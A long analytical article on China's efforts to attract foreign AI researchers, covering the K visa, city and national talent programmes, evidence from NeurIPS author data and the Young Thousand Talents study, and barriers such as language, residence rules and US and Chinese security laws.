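Shin Young-chul's package in Shenzhen is one example of what a city can add. Shin, a Korean structural biologist rather than an AI researcher, moved from Harvard Medical School to the Southern University of Science and Technology in 2022. The Korea Times reported the terms in *What China offered a Korean researcher to live, work in Shenzhen* (2026). Shenzhen placed him in "Class C" of the Peacock Plan, the talent programme it started in 2011, and paid him a bonus of 50 million won (about $32,000). His yearly income after tax, including the city's incentives, was 240 million won (about $154,000).

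The rest of the package would be hard for an employer to provide alone. Shin gets priority when applying for research funds and a guaranteed school place for his children. He can rent public housing at a discount or take a cash subsidy. If he buys a home, he is exempt from the usual requirement of local household registration or more than three years of social insurance payments. He also has permanent residence and a provincial talent card that lets him go to the front of the queue at airports and banks.

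Shenzhen classified Shin only after he had arrived, however, so a researcher considering a move cannot count on the city's money as they could on a salary in a contract. Shin moved because of an offer from Maofu Liao, the head of his Harvard laboratory, who had moved to Shenzhen first. The equipment was also a strong attraction. Shin's field depends on cryo-electron microscopes, and he counted six at his new university and five in all of Korea.

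Before the K visa came into force, China Briefing said that some cities, such as Shenzhen and Hangzhou, might add start-up grants or subsidised housing for visa holders.

National funding is harder to summarize because so much of it is aimed at Chinese returnees. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, runs two schemes. Its Research Fund for International Scientists is for foreign nationals who work at a Chinese institution, with separate grants for junior and senior researchers. Its Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), which mainly serves returnees, is for people up to 40 who give up a research post abroad and take a full-time one in China. When it launched in 2021, the overseas fund offered between 1 and 3 million yuan over three years. The Chinese institution submits the application for both schemes.

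China's best-known national talent programme was the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. Chinese officials stopped mentioning it in public after American authorities started investigating scientists who had taken its money. Reuters reported in August 2023 that a programme called Qiming, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had taken over much of its role. Typical signing bonuses were 3 to 5 million yuan, then about $420,000 to $700,000, and recruits also got help with buying a home. Reuters was writing mostly about chip engineers. The government does not name Qiming's recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how many are AI researchers, or how many are foreign nationals rather than returnees.

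Some schemes are meant for foreigners, but they fund visits more than careers. The Ministry of Science and Technology has run the Talented Young Scientist Programme, which has an age cap of 45, since 2013. Its guide for applicants, *2026年度国际杰青计划项目申报指南*, gives the aims as building research capacity in partner countries and supporting the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas investment and cooperation. These aims are closer to development aid than to recruiting for a leading AI laboratory. The Chinese host must issue the invitation, help with the visa and residence permit, and support the visitor until the grant arrives. The post must not involve classified work.

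An exchange scheme that the Chinese Academy of Sciences advertised to its institutes for 2026 works in much the same way. It funds visits, internships and short-term jobs for young people who study, studied or work abroad. Individuals cannot apply, and each Chinese institution can propose at most two projects of each kind. Applications for 2026 closed on 19 April, and projects had to finish by the end of December.

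Universities set their own pay on top of this. Times Higher Education reports that leading universities have offered competitive salaries and bonuses to researchers from abroad, particularly from Asia and Africa. For a non-Chinese AI researcher, a good contract from one of them is probably worth more than any national scheme, because it provides both an income and access to the work route.

### Recruiting them as students

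A foreigner who comes to China as a student needs a university place but not an employer. The state also pays for many foreign students. The Chinese Government Scholarship is only for non-Chinese citizens, so Chinese people abroad cannot use it unless they have changed nationality. According to a checklist from the China Scholarship Council, the usual age limits are 25 for a bachelor's degree, 35 for a master's and 40 for a doctorate. Students on courses taught in Chinese need a certificate from the official language test, at level three for a bachelor's degree and level four for postgraduate study.

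The council also funds visitors who are not taking a degree. People up to the age of 50 with a master's degree or the rank of associate professor can come as senior visiting students. Unlike most of the research grants, this funding is open to people without a job in China.

China Daily's article on the K visa includes a scientist for whom the student route worked. Dambaru Ballab Kattel, from Nepal, earned a doctorate at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and was the first international student at its Institute of Tibetan Plateau Research. After research in Germany and a university post in Pakistan, he returned to the institute in 2016 on one of the academy's fellowships for foreign scientists. He praised the new visa warmly, though China Daily is a state newspaper and was unlikely to quote a scientist who had found the experience disappointing. His career is still a good example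 of how the student route can help, because his host already knew him when he returned and he was used to living in China.

In September 2026 Xi Jinping invited 100,000 young Americans to China, twice the number in a similar invitation in 2023. The 2023 invitation was for exchange and study programmes over five years, and such programmes can be as short as a summer tour. Few of the young Americans who accept the new invitation will be studying machine learning, and fewer still will be close to a doctorate. If the invitation produces any AI researchers for China, it will take many years.

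### What a 32-year-old without a job offer can do

Suppose a 32-year-old Indian citizen finished a doctorate in machine learning in Bengaluru last year, has a few good papers and wants to work in China, but has no offer there. The government designed the K visa for people much like this. The degree is in the right field, and the applicant is within every age limit suggested so far. The university would have to count as recognised or renowned, which is likely for a leading Indian institute. But Bengaluru is in Karnataka, so the application would go to the consulate in Mumbai, and neither the consulate's October notice nor the ministry's instructions explain how to apply. The applicant could ask the consulate by email and might get a favourable answer, but it would be unwise to plan around one.

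A tourist visa is available, and the consulate asks for bank statements showing an average balance of at least 100,000 rupees over six months. Using this visa to look for a job is risky. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, China can bar foreigners for one to five years for false statements in a visa application, according to CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* (2026).

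The F visa is more promising. It covers exchanges and visits, and an individual can write the letter of invitation. A professor in Beijing who has read one of the researcher's papers could write it, giving the dates, the reason for the visit and who will pay. The researcher could then spend a few weeks giving talks and meeting possible employers, without a salary. If the professor's institution is eligible, it could also put the researcher forward for a short exchange scheme, though the next round will probably not open until 2027.

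The other way to enter China without an employer is to return to study. A second doctorate makes little sense, but the scholarship for senior visiting students would cover someone with this background for a year or so in a Chinese laboratory, at a student's income. That is a considerable sacrifice for a machine-learning graduate who could earn a company salary in Bengaluru or London.

A researcher who has just finished a doctorate cannot get an R visa for now unless their papers are exceptional or a Chinese institution will vouch for them. Such a researcher is young enough for the large grants for young scientists from overseas, but lacks the established post abroad that recipients must give up, and would need a Chinese university to apply on their behalf. The intern permit is not open to Indians.

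Once a Chinese company or university makes an offer, most of these difficulties disappear. In Beijing, the employer could use the scheme for recent graduates if the offer comes soon enough after the doctorate and the city has not filled its quota. The employer would obtain the work permit notice, and the researcher would take it to the consulate in Mumbai to apply for a Z visa. Express processing takes four working days once the consulate has the passport. If the job were in Shenzhen, the city might add housing and cash. In Shanghai, the doctorate would eventually help with permanent residence. The hard part is getting an offer while still in Bengaluru, and the K visa was supposed to let people go to China to look for one.

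## Have China's offers or America's restrictions brought foreign researchers to China?

It is too early to say whether the K visa or the latest American restrictions have brought any foreign AI researchers to China. The Carnegie study cannot show their effect, because the people in it submitted their papers before either took effect. The best study of one of China's older talent programmes found that it recruited good young scientists, although the strongest candidates tended to decline. Nearly all the recruits were Chinese. A few foreigners have moved to China since 2025, but in the clearest case in AI, the researcher accepted his post before the K visa existed.

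### Papers submitted in May 2025

Full papers for the 2025 conference were due by 15 May, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025*, and every author needed an OpenReview profile by then. Ma and Yang later used these profiles. The main policies that people now want to judge by the results came after that deadline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Deadline for full NeurIPS papers |
| 7 August 2025 | Premier Li Qiang signs the K visa order |
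| September 2025 | President Trump announces a $100,000 fee for new H-1B applicants |
| 1 October 2025 | The K visa takes effect |
| July 2026 | The United States limits student visas to four years |

Some researchers may have changed jobs after May 2025 and updated their profiles before Ma and Yang collected them. Very few could have moved because of the K visa, since embassies had still not published instructions for applying by late December 2025.

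The timing argument is weaker for research grants, since China was offering some of them more than a decade earlier. The low number of foreign-origin researchers in 2025 suggests that those grants had not drawn many foreigners into AI, but it cannot show how many would have come without the grants. The Straits Times dates China's wider opening to "the past two years", only about seven months of which fell before the deadline.

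One American restriction, a June 2020 proclamation that suspended entry for certain Chinese students and researchers, is old enough to have affected the results. The Carnegie Endowment links to it when naming tighter visa rules as a likely reason for China's higher retention. A student kept out in 2020 could have finished a doctorate in Beijing by 2025. Because the proclamation applied only to people from China, it could help China keep its own graduates but gave researchers from other countries no reason to move there.

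### What a fair test would compare

A later edition of the study could detect growth in the number of foreign-origin researchers in China only if the increase were fairly large. With a sample of the same size, the count would have to rise from about 100 to about 130 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The true threshold is probably higher, because co-authors often share a workplace. The 2026 conference is too soon for a good test, because a foreigner who decided to move in late 2025 would have had only a few months to arrive, start a project and finish a paper.

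Even a clear rise in the number of foreign researchers moving to China would not be enough to show why they came, because the H-1B fee and the K visa arrived within weeks of each other, while Chinese AI companies were also becoming more attractive employers. Separating these influences would require comparing people affected by one policy with similar people who were not affected by it.

One could test the effect of the H-1B fee by comparing new machine-learning graduates with American job offers who are Indian, and whose employers would have to pay the fee, with those who are American and need no visa. If the Indians began to take jobs in China more often and the Americans did not, the fee would be a plausible cause. One could test the K visa by comparing young scientists just under the age limit with those just over it, but the Chinese government has not announced a limit. Grants would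 be the easiest to test. A funder could compare how many applicants who narrowly won a grant and how many who narrowly missed one were working in China a few years later.

### The Young Thousand Talents programme

The closest thing to such a test is Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang's evaluation of the Young Thousand Talents programme, published in Science in January 2023. China set up the programme in 2010 as the junior branch of the Thousand Talents Plan, for scientists aged 40 and under who were working abroad. According to Inside Higher Ed, it paid them 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) tax-free and gave them between 1 million and 3 million yuan to start a laboratory.

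Shi, Liu and Wang studied the first four cohorts, 721 people chosen between 2011 and 2013. According to South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*, they compared 73 people who declined the offer and stayed abroad with 339 people with foreign doctorates who accepted and then spent at least five years doing research in China.

The two groups were already quite different when the offers arrived. The figures below come from *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, published by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. It gives the size of the first group as 399, which is probably a misprint.

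| Before any move | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Publications a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Annual research grants (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Productivity compared with early-career scientists in the United States who had Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The difference in faculty posts is much larger than the difference in publications. HKU Business School (2023) notes that most of the people who accepted were postdocs or research fellows in somebody else's laboratory. The programme offered them laboratories of their own, which most of those who declined already had. Wang told Times Higher Education that the offer was much less attractive to researchers who could already fund their own research programmes overseas. An AI researcher with a well-funded position in California or London would presumably find it easy to turn down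 for the same reason.

In the second part of the study, the team matched each returnee with someone who had stayed abroad, had graduated from the same university in the same field at about the same time, and had a similar early record. After the move, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than those who stayed abroad. They had slightly fewer papers as first author but 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory.

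Funding and staff explain much of the returnees' advantage. Adjusting for funding and the size of research groups reduced their advantage in last-author papers from 2.4 times to 1.4 times and nearly eliminated their advantage in total output. The returnees did best in chemistry and the life sciences, which require expensive equipment and large teams. It is hard to know whether AI would follow the same pattern, since machine-learning researchers may not need a wet laboratory but may need many chips.

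The output figures may slightly overstate the programme's results, because the 339 exclude people who left China within five years. If less successful recruits were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have a better average record than the full intake. A matched comparison also cannot rule out that people returned because they had good reason to expect to do well in China.

The design cannot show whether the money caused anyone to move. Everyone in the first comparison had received an offer, so it shows which scientists accepted but not how many of them would have returned without one. Measuring that would require a group who wanted to return but received no offer.

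The study of the Young Thousand Talents programme mainly covered Chinese scientists. The programme was open to any nationality, but few non-Chinese researchers used it, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. A later study, *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024), covers 1,563 recruits chosen between 2011 and 2018, including computer scientists, and also describes the main target as young Chinese scholars abroad. A foreign postdoc might want a laboratory as much as a Chinese one does, but neither study shows whether the offer of a laboratory would be enough to bring a foreigner to China.

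Other schemes did not always involve moving to China. *The Best are yet to Come* (Zweig, Kang and Wang, 2022) compared full-time with part-time returnees in three national programmes. The senior Thousand Talents Plan often led to part-time posts in China for professors who kept their main jobs abroad, according to experts cited in a CNN report, *In the race to attract the world’s smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025). A count of awards would therefore overstate the number of scientists who went to live in China.

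### How many foreigners work in China?

China's immigration statistics give only a rough background because the available totals don't separate researchers from teachers, managers, students and spouses. The Nation Thailand's *China launches new K visa to lure STEM talent* (2025) repeats a People's Daily figure of almost 970,000 foreigners living in China at the end of 2015. The number fell sharply during the pandemic, and the OECD put it at 531,000 at the end of 2021, including about 66,000 Americans (12.5 percent).

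By January 2024 the number of foreign residents in China had recovered to 85 percent of its level at the end of 2019, and the authorities had issued 711,000 residence permits during 2023, according to City News Service's *Foreign resident numbers in China rebound to 85% of 2019 levels* (2024). The number of permits issued in a year is not comparable with the number of residents.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai sees record-high expat accommodation registrations in 2025* (2026) reports that the city issued more than 200,000 visas and residence permits to foreigners in 2025, for the second year running. It also reports that the city has issued more than 10,000 of the new permanent resident cards since December 2023. All of China granted fewer than 10,000 permanent residence permits between 2004 and 2015, so this looks like a large increase, though some of the new cards may have gone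 to people exchanging an old one.

No count of K visas has surfaced. China Daily's *Foreign arrivals surge in third quarter* (2026) gives an official total of 8.99 million visa-free arrivals for the third quarter of 2026, but these visitors did not use K visas, and most were presumably tourists and business travellers. The only figure on demand for the visa comes from Edward Hu, who directs immigration work at the consultancy Newland Chase in Shanghai. He said in autumn 2025 that enquiries about it had risen by more than 30 percent since August, with keen interest from India, Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States. However, people can enquire without intending to apply, and the number of enquiries before the rise is unknown.

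The best available figure for AI is still the estimate of about 100 foreign-origin researchers in the Carnegie sample. If authors outside the sample are similar, the whole conference would have roughly 250 such researchers, though not all of them would be foreign citizens.

### Foreigners who have moved since 2025

Alex Lamb is the best-documented foreign AI researcher to have moved to China recently. He earned his first degree at Johns Hopkins University and a doctorate in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2025). He later worked at Amazon, Google and Microsoft's research laboratory in New York. He has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua University's College of AI since June 2025, according to his staff page, *Alex Lamb*.

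Lamb had not always thought highly of Chinese research. In a 2017 video, he said Chinese institutions did 5 to 15 percent of AI research, according to the South China Morning Post's *Senior AI scientist Alex Lamb once shrugged off China*. He confirmed his move to China in a comment under the same video.

Neither the K visa nor the H-1B fee can explain Lamb's decision. In *The Complementary in the Competitive* (2026), an interview with the state-run magazine Beijing Review, he says he accepted Tsinghua's offer around the time DeepSeek caught the world's attention, which would be the winter of 2024–25. A version of the Guancha article on a Chinese-language website nevertheless uses his move as an example, opening with a line about American attacks on science pushing researchers out.

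Lamb's case also shows that the Carnegie figures could easily miss a recent arrival. He started at Tsinghua a few weeks after the deadline for the 2025 conference. If he has a paper there, the study could have placed him in either the United States or China, depending on when he updated his profile. It would count him as US-origin in both cases.

Justin, an American who studied at the University of California, came to Tsinghua for a doctorate in AI. On a podcast recorded there by the American physicist Steve Hsu, he says he got a place with a leading professor "because I'm American". By his account, most professors can take about two domestic students a year and one or two from abroad, and few people apply for the foreign places. Chinese students compete fiercely for the domestic ones. Justin also says he always has access to chips when he needs to run an experiment.

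The other American, Gabriel, grew up in Hong Kong and was finishing an undergraduate degree in computer science at Tsinghua. If both stay in China and publish at NeurIPS, Gabriel will count as Chinese-origin and Justin as US-origin. China would therefore improve the 30 to 1 ratio by recruiting Americans as doctoral students, but not as undergraduates.

The most famous recent arrival is Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry and left the University of California, Berkeley, for Tsinghua in July 2026. He will lead an institute that uses AI to discover new materials to help with problems such as water shortages, according to Xin (2026), in *Nobel-winning scientist Omar Yaghi joins China’s Tsinghua University from the US*. He is more a user of AI than an AI researcher, so a study of NeurIPS authors would probably not count his move.

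The New York Times' *Nobel-winning US chemist will move to China to lead AI institute* (2026) describes Yaghi's departure in the context of the Trump administration's disruption of science funding. The disruption may have contributed to his move, but his ties to China predate it. Politis' *Nobel Chemist's Move From US to China Signals Shift* reports that Yaghi, who was born in Jordan, had been an honorary professor at Tsinghua since 2022, and that about half of the roughly 200 researchers he has trained are Chinese.

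Most scientists on lists of those who have gone to China are Chinese. Yaghi is the clear exception in the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). That list also includes two AI researchers, Ling Haibin and Liang Jie, but they belong with the returnees. McCarthy and colleagues counted at least 85 scientists who left American posts for full-time ones in China between the start of 2024 and autumn 2025. More than half a dozen worked in AI, and most of the 85 were part of what the reporters call a "reverse brain drain".

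These lists also depend on reports that can be wrong. In November 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the neuroscientist Doris Tsao was opening a laboratory in China. Tsao then said she was staying in California to launch a research organisation there, according to The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026).

### What American restrictions have done

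The H-1B fee should matter most to Indians, who make up about 70 percent of the visa's recipients. It will bring an Indian AI researcher to China only if it closes off an American job and the researcher prefers working in China to working in Bengaluru, London or Singapore. The Chinese government cannot have designed the K visa as a response to the fee, since it signed the order creating the visa about six weeks before the United States announced the fee.

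The newer limit on student visas may have a slower effect. Chen (2026) reports in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* that the limit has worried Chinese students in America and those planning to go. American doctorates in computer science often take five years or more, so many students would need an extension to finish. Students who choose another country because of the rule will not have doctorates until about 2030.

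The White House has also pushed for deep cuts to federal research budgets. By autumn 2025 Congress seemed likely to reject the most drastic ones, but the uncertainty was already affecting university laboratories. McCarthy and colleagues found that Chinese institutions were eager to benefit. In July 2025 China's National Natural Science Foundation opened an extra round of its fund for young scientists from overseas. A recruiter in Jiangsu province said the Qiming programme had added an intake that summer solely for people from the United States and Europe, which he called "unprecedented".

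Lu Wuyuan, a protein chemist at Fudan University in Shanghai, described a "clear surge" in job applications from overseas, but it is unclear from his remark how many of the applicants were foreign. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, offered China as a "safe harbor" to Chinese and Chinese-American scholars, which suggests officials thought these scholars were the most likely to come.

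There is much better evidence that American pressure has sent scientists of Chinese descent to China. The China Initiative, which the first Trump administration launched in 2018, investigated researchers suspected of passing secrets to China or hiding their links with it. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and his collaborators found that departures of US-based scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and that two thirds of those who left went to China. The study did not include scientists from other backgrounds, who had less reason to fear the investigations.

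The longer trend is in the same direction. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes a Stanford analysis in which the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The analysis defines a returnee as an "ethnically Chinese" scientist whose affiliation moves from overseas to China, so a few may be foreign citizens, such as Chinese-Americans who had never lived in China. The data end in 2022, so they cannot reflect the second Trump administration's actions.

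Most Chinese researchers in America still choose to stay. McCarthy and colleagues found that more than 83 percent of the Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still living in the United States in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang found the same tendency among Chinese-origin AI researchers. Of the 13 in their sample who left American institutions, 3 went to countries other than China.

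So far in 2026, nobody has published a count of where foreigners go when American rules put them off. The press lists can't provide one because they include only scientists who went to China, and would leave out an Iranian who gave up on California and chose Toronto. A useful count would start with people who had planned to work in the United States and record where each of them ended up, including at home.

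### Singapore and South Korea

The Carnegie study suggests that South Korea and Singapore were gaining ground before the latest restrictions. South Korea keeps 77 percent of its graduates, the second-highest rate in the study and 8 percentage points above China's. KAIST, its leading science and technology university, rose twelve places to third in Carnegie's ranking of institutions. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th, and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th.

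Not all of these gains came from attracting foreigners. South Korea's retention rate measures how many Koreans, or at least people with Korean first degrees, stay in the country. Singapore is a more likely rival to China for foreign researchers. Its population is small, so its two universities probably needed many people from abroad to rise that far, though their own graduates may have helped. Yisu Zhou of Duke Kunshan University, quoted by Times Higher Education, lists Singapore, Hong Kong and Macao as places where Chinese scientists leaving America may go instead of the mainland.

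Europe became slightly more attractive as a place to work, even though ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of Carnegie's ranking. The share of Indian researchers working in the United States also fell, before the H-1B fee was introduced. Few Indian researchers can have gone to China. By the earlier estimates, about half of the 100 foreign-origin researchers in China took their first degree in the United States. That leaves about 50 from India and all other countries combined.

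About 3,000 researchers in the sample took their first degree in a country other than China or the United States, but only about 2,590 work in one. These countries are therefore still losing researchers overall, despite Singapore's rise. They do attract Chinese graduates, however. Of the 1,830 Chinese-origin researchers working abroad, about 1,480 are in the United States. The other 350 or so are more than three times the number of foreign-origin researchers in China.

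## Why do so few foreign AI researchers move to China?

Most foreign AI researchers do not speak Mandarin, which is probably the main reason so few of them work in China. Those who go find it hard to settle permanently, and the American and Chinese governments have both made it riskier to have a career that spans the two countries. A better visa would help people settle but would do little about the language barrier or the career risk. This ranking is a judgement based on laws, a few statistics and the experience of individuals, since there seems to be no survey of foreign AI researchers who considered moving to China and decided against it.

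### Working in Mandarin

AI researchers everywhere read and publish in English, so a foreigner in a Chinese laboratory can follow the science. But colleagues mostly hold meetings, write internal documents and fill in grant forms in Chinese, which makes the rest of the job harder. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* lists Mandarin's dominance at work among the factors that could deter many people from moving, though this is analysts' opinion rather than a survey result.

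The few known cases are consistent with language being a barrier. Alex Lamb and Justin, the American doctoral student, both went to Tsinghua University rather than a company. A professor can run a research group in English, since Chinese doctoral students have to write English papers anyway, whereas a new engineer at a company joins a team that already works in Chinese. Language probably also makes some people leave, because a researcher who cannot follow management meetings is unlikely to become a manager.

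### Blocked websites and AI models

China blocks Google's services, including Google Scholar, which many researchers use to find papers. Since 2023 people on the mainland have also needed a workaround to open Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope. Many universities and companies have authorised international connections, and individuals often use virtual private networks (VPNs), although the government permits only those it has licensed.

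The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access by not offering their models in mainland China, which inconveniences researchers who are used to writing code with them. Using those models at a Chinese company may also attract Chinese regulators' attention. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA cites a September 2026 report by Gizmodo that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. That investigation concerns customers' data rather than employees' own use of the models, but a cautious employer might restrict both.

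For a machine-learning researcher with a good university internet connection, China's internet controls are probably more of an irritation than a reason to refuse a job. They may matter more to a partner or child who wants to keep in touch with friends back home.

### Permanent residence

The 2020 census counted about 846,000 foreigners in mainland China, or 0.06 percent of the population. Few of them can expect to stay permanently. China granted an average of fewer than 850 permanent residence permits a year between 2004 and 2015, while the United States issues roughly a million green cards a year, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

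That gap of more than a thousand to one exaggerates the difference in odds, because far more foreigners live in the United States. But the odds in China were still poor, since 850 permits a year is less than one for every thousand foreigners living there at the end of 2015.

China has since become more generous, at least in Shanghai, but the foundation notes that the government's announcement of the K visa did not mention any path to permanent residence or citizenship.

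The difficulty of getting permanent residence in China probably does more to make foreign researchers leave than to stop them from coming. A 28-year-old on a three-year research contract does not yet need it. Ten years later, the same person may have children, a mortgage and a right to remain that depends on keeping a job. China's disadvantage relative to America also varies by nationality. It is smaller for Indians, who face very long waits for employment-based green cards because American law limits how many can go to people from each country. But Indians can also consider Canada or Britain.

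### Pay, hours and chips

Pay is no longer an obvious obstacle. Damien Ma said salaries at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are "pretty comparable" with Silicon Valley's, according to The News International. Universities can also pay well. The income The Korea Times reported for Shin Young-chul, the Korean biologist in Shenzhen, is good for an academic even by American standards.

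The exception is at the very top, where Meta offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. China would most like to hire the foreigners who can get such offers, but they are the least likely to come. The Young Thousand Talents programme had the same problem with Chinese scientists, since those who declined its offers usually already had good posts abroad.

Working hours put some people off. Chinese technology companies are known for "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. China's Supreme People's Court declared it illegal in 2021, but long hours remain common. Some AI start-ups in San Francisco have adopted similar schedules, so working hours in China and the United States differ less than China's reputation suggests.

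Access to computing power depends on the job. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese grants can pay for more chips, but they don't remove the restrictions on the best American ones. A researcher who wants to train the largest models therefore has a strong reason to prefer California, though an academic may hardly notice the restrictions, as Justin's experience at Tsinghua suggests.

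### Partners and children

A spouse who enters on a family permit needs a separate work permit to take a job. Chinese state schools teach in Mandarin, and international schools in Beijing and Shanghai commonly charge more than 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) a year per child. A researcher with two children could spend a large part of an academic salary on fees.

Money can solve much of this. Shenzhen guaranteed school places for Shin's children. A national tax concession, due to run until the end of 2027, also lets foreign employees exclude reasonable school fees and rent from their taxable income. But Shin received his package as an established scientist, and a researcher who has just finished a doctorate would be less likely to get one.

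### The K visa backlash of autumn 2025

China announced the K visa in August 2025 to little notice. After President Trump announced the H-1B fee in September, commentators abroad began to present the K visa as China's alternative. By the time it took effect on 1 October, many Chinese internet users were angry about it.

The job market was the main reason. About 12.2 million students were due to graduate from Chinese universities in 2025. In August the official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who were not in education reached 18.9 percent, the highest since the government changed how it calculates the rate in late 2023. To graduates struggling to find work, a visa open to foreigners with a bachelor's degree and no job offer seemed likely to bring more competition.

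Prominent influencers accused the government of inviting foreigners to take Chinese jobs, according to *China's foreign talent visa faces domestic backlash* (2025), Semafor's summary of the New York Times report *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks.* Other critics feared that people would use the visa to immigrate fraudulently, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada found that anti-immigrant comments were widespread. Some internet users welcomed the visa, and nobody knows how closely the online argument matched public opinion.

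The People's Daily replied on 30 September, the day before the visa launched. Its commentary praised China for seizing an opportunity while other countries were turning inward, and dismissed "strange rumours" about the visa. It predicted that no "immigration crisis" would follow and urged readers to have "cultural confidence", according to a translation in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. State media also insisted that jobs were available and cited Canada as a country that recruits skilled foreigners well.

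Much of the anger came from the mistaken belief that the visa lets its holders take a salaried job without a work permit. The government was partly to blame for the confusion. It had not consulted the public or published detailed conditions, so many people guessed that the rules would be loose.

The critics also worried mostly about ordinary graduate jobs, which experienced AI researchers do not compete for. But the K visa covers both graduates and experienced researchers, and a government that wanted only the researchers could have set stricter requirements.

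Some foreigners who read the comments may have decided they would not be welcome, but the backlash probably had a more important effect on officials. If Wilde is right, caution after the public debate helped to delay the visa's application procedures, which kept foreigners out.

### American rules on joining Chinese programmes

American researchers can legally take a job at a Chinese university, but doing so may make it harder to return. ChinaFile's *How to Be a Chinese Scientist without Being China’s Scientist* describes an early restriction, a provision in a 2018 defence law against Defense Department grants to researchers in Chinese talent programmes. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, also began investigating foreign influence on research it funded. Several universities dismissed academics as a result, according to The Scientist's *US-China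 Tensions Leave Some Researchers on Edge*.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 extended the restriction to federal research funding generally. Applicants must disclose their foreign posts and funding, and certify that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The definition covers programs that have a sponsor in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia and require participants to do things such as pass on research results without permission or hide the arrangement. An ordinary job at Tsinghua would not obviously qualify, but a generous talent grant with a vague contract might.

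These rules mainly deter people who want to keep a post in each country. Someone who moves to China full-time has usually given up American federal funding anyway, so the rules affect them only if they try to return. The rules still matter for full-time moves because a visiting post is a good way to find out whether China suits a person, and they make even a short visit look risky.

US export rules in force since October 2022 require American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before they support the production of certain advanced chips in China. These rules could affect someone who designs AI hardware, but not most people who write machine-learning papers.

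Prosecutions may have frightened people more than funding rules did. By 2019, several scientists in the US and China were refusing to be interviewed for Physics Today's *Trade wars and other geopolitical tensions strain US-China scientific collaborations*. In one well-known case, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, in 2021 of lying about his involvement in the Thousand Talents Plan and of tax offences. The pressure eventually led him to move to China, where he took a full-time post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025.

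The same pressure has encouraged scientists of Chinese origin to leave the United States. The Princeton team that measured these departures, working with colleagues at Harvard and MIT, found pervasive fear in a survey, according to The Wire China.

The slower effect on most other foreigners is that they meet fewer people who work in China. Shin and Omar Yaghi both had close contacts there before they moved. Such connections are becoming rarer in AI. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that American researchers now worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities".

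The dispute over the NeurIPS sanctions rule created another problem for researchers already in China. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would not count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work, even after the organisers apologised. Foreigners who may later apply for jobs in Europe or America need such papers. If Chinese institutions give them less weight, time spent working in China will count for less elsewhere.

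### Chinese security law and travel limits

China's exit and entry law has long allowed the authorities to stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case, or if they are parties to an unresolved civil case and a court orders it. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, widened the definition of spying to include obtaining documents and data that relate to national security and interests. AI researchers handle large amounts of data and may not know which of it the authorities consider sensitive.

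Foreign governments have reported that China refused to let some of their citizens leave, often because of security investigations, according to *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2026). In June 2026, Chinese authorities also arrested Min Zin, an American expert on Myanmar accused of endangering national security. The US government considers his detention wrongful. Neither example involves AI, and a machine-learning researcher is presumably very unlikely to be arrested this way, but the consequences are severe enough that some people will not take a job in China.

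China tightened its border rules again in 2026. The new regulation took effect on 15 September, according to the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). Its exit bans apply to Chinese citizens, as Zhou explains in *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026), written for the law firm DLA Piper, although news coverage made the regulation sound like a new danger for foreign researchers. One ban covers people who break export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed time limit, and the authorities can withhold notice of a ban if giving it might affect national security.

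For foreigners, the regulation covers entry to China. The entry ban for false statements is harsher than the old penalty, usually a refused visa. People on China's sanctions and countermeasure lists may also be unable to enter. Short visits are otherwise much as before. Citizens of 50 countries can still visit for up to 30 days without a visa for approved purposes, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026).

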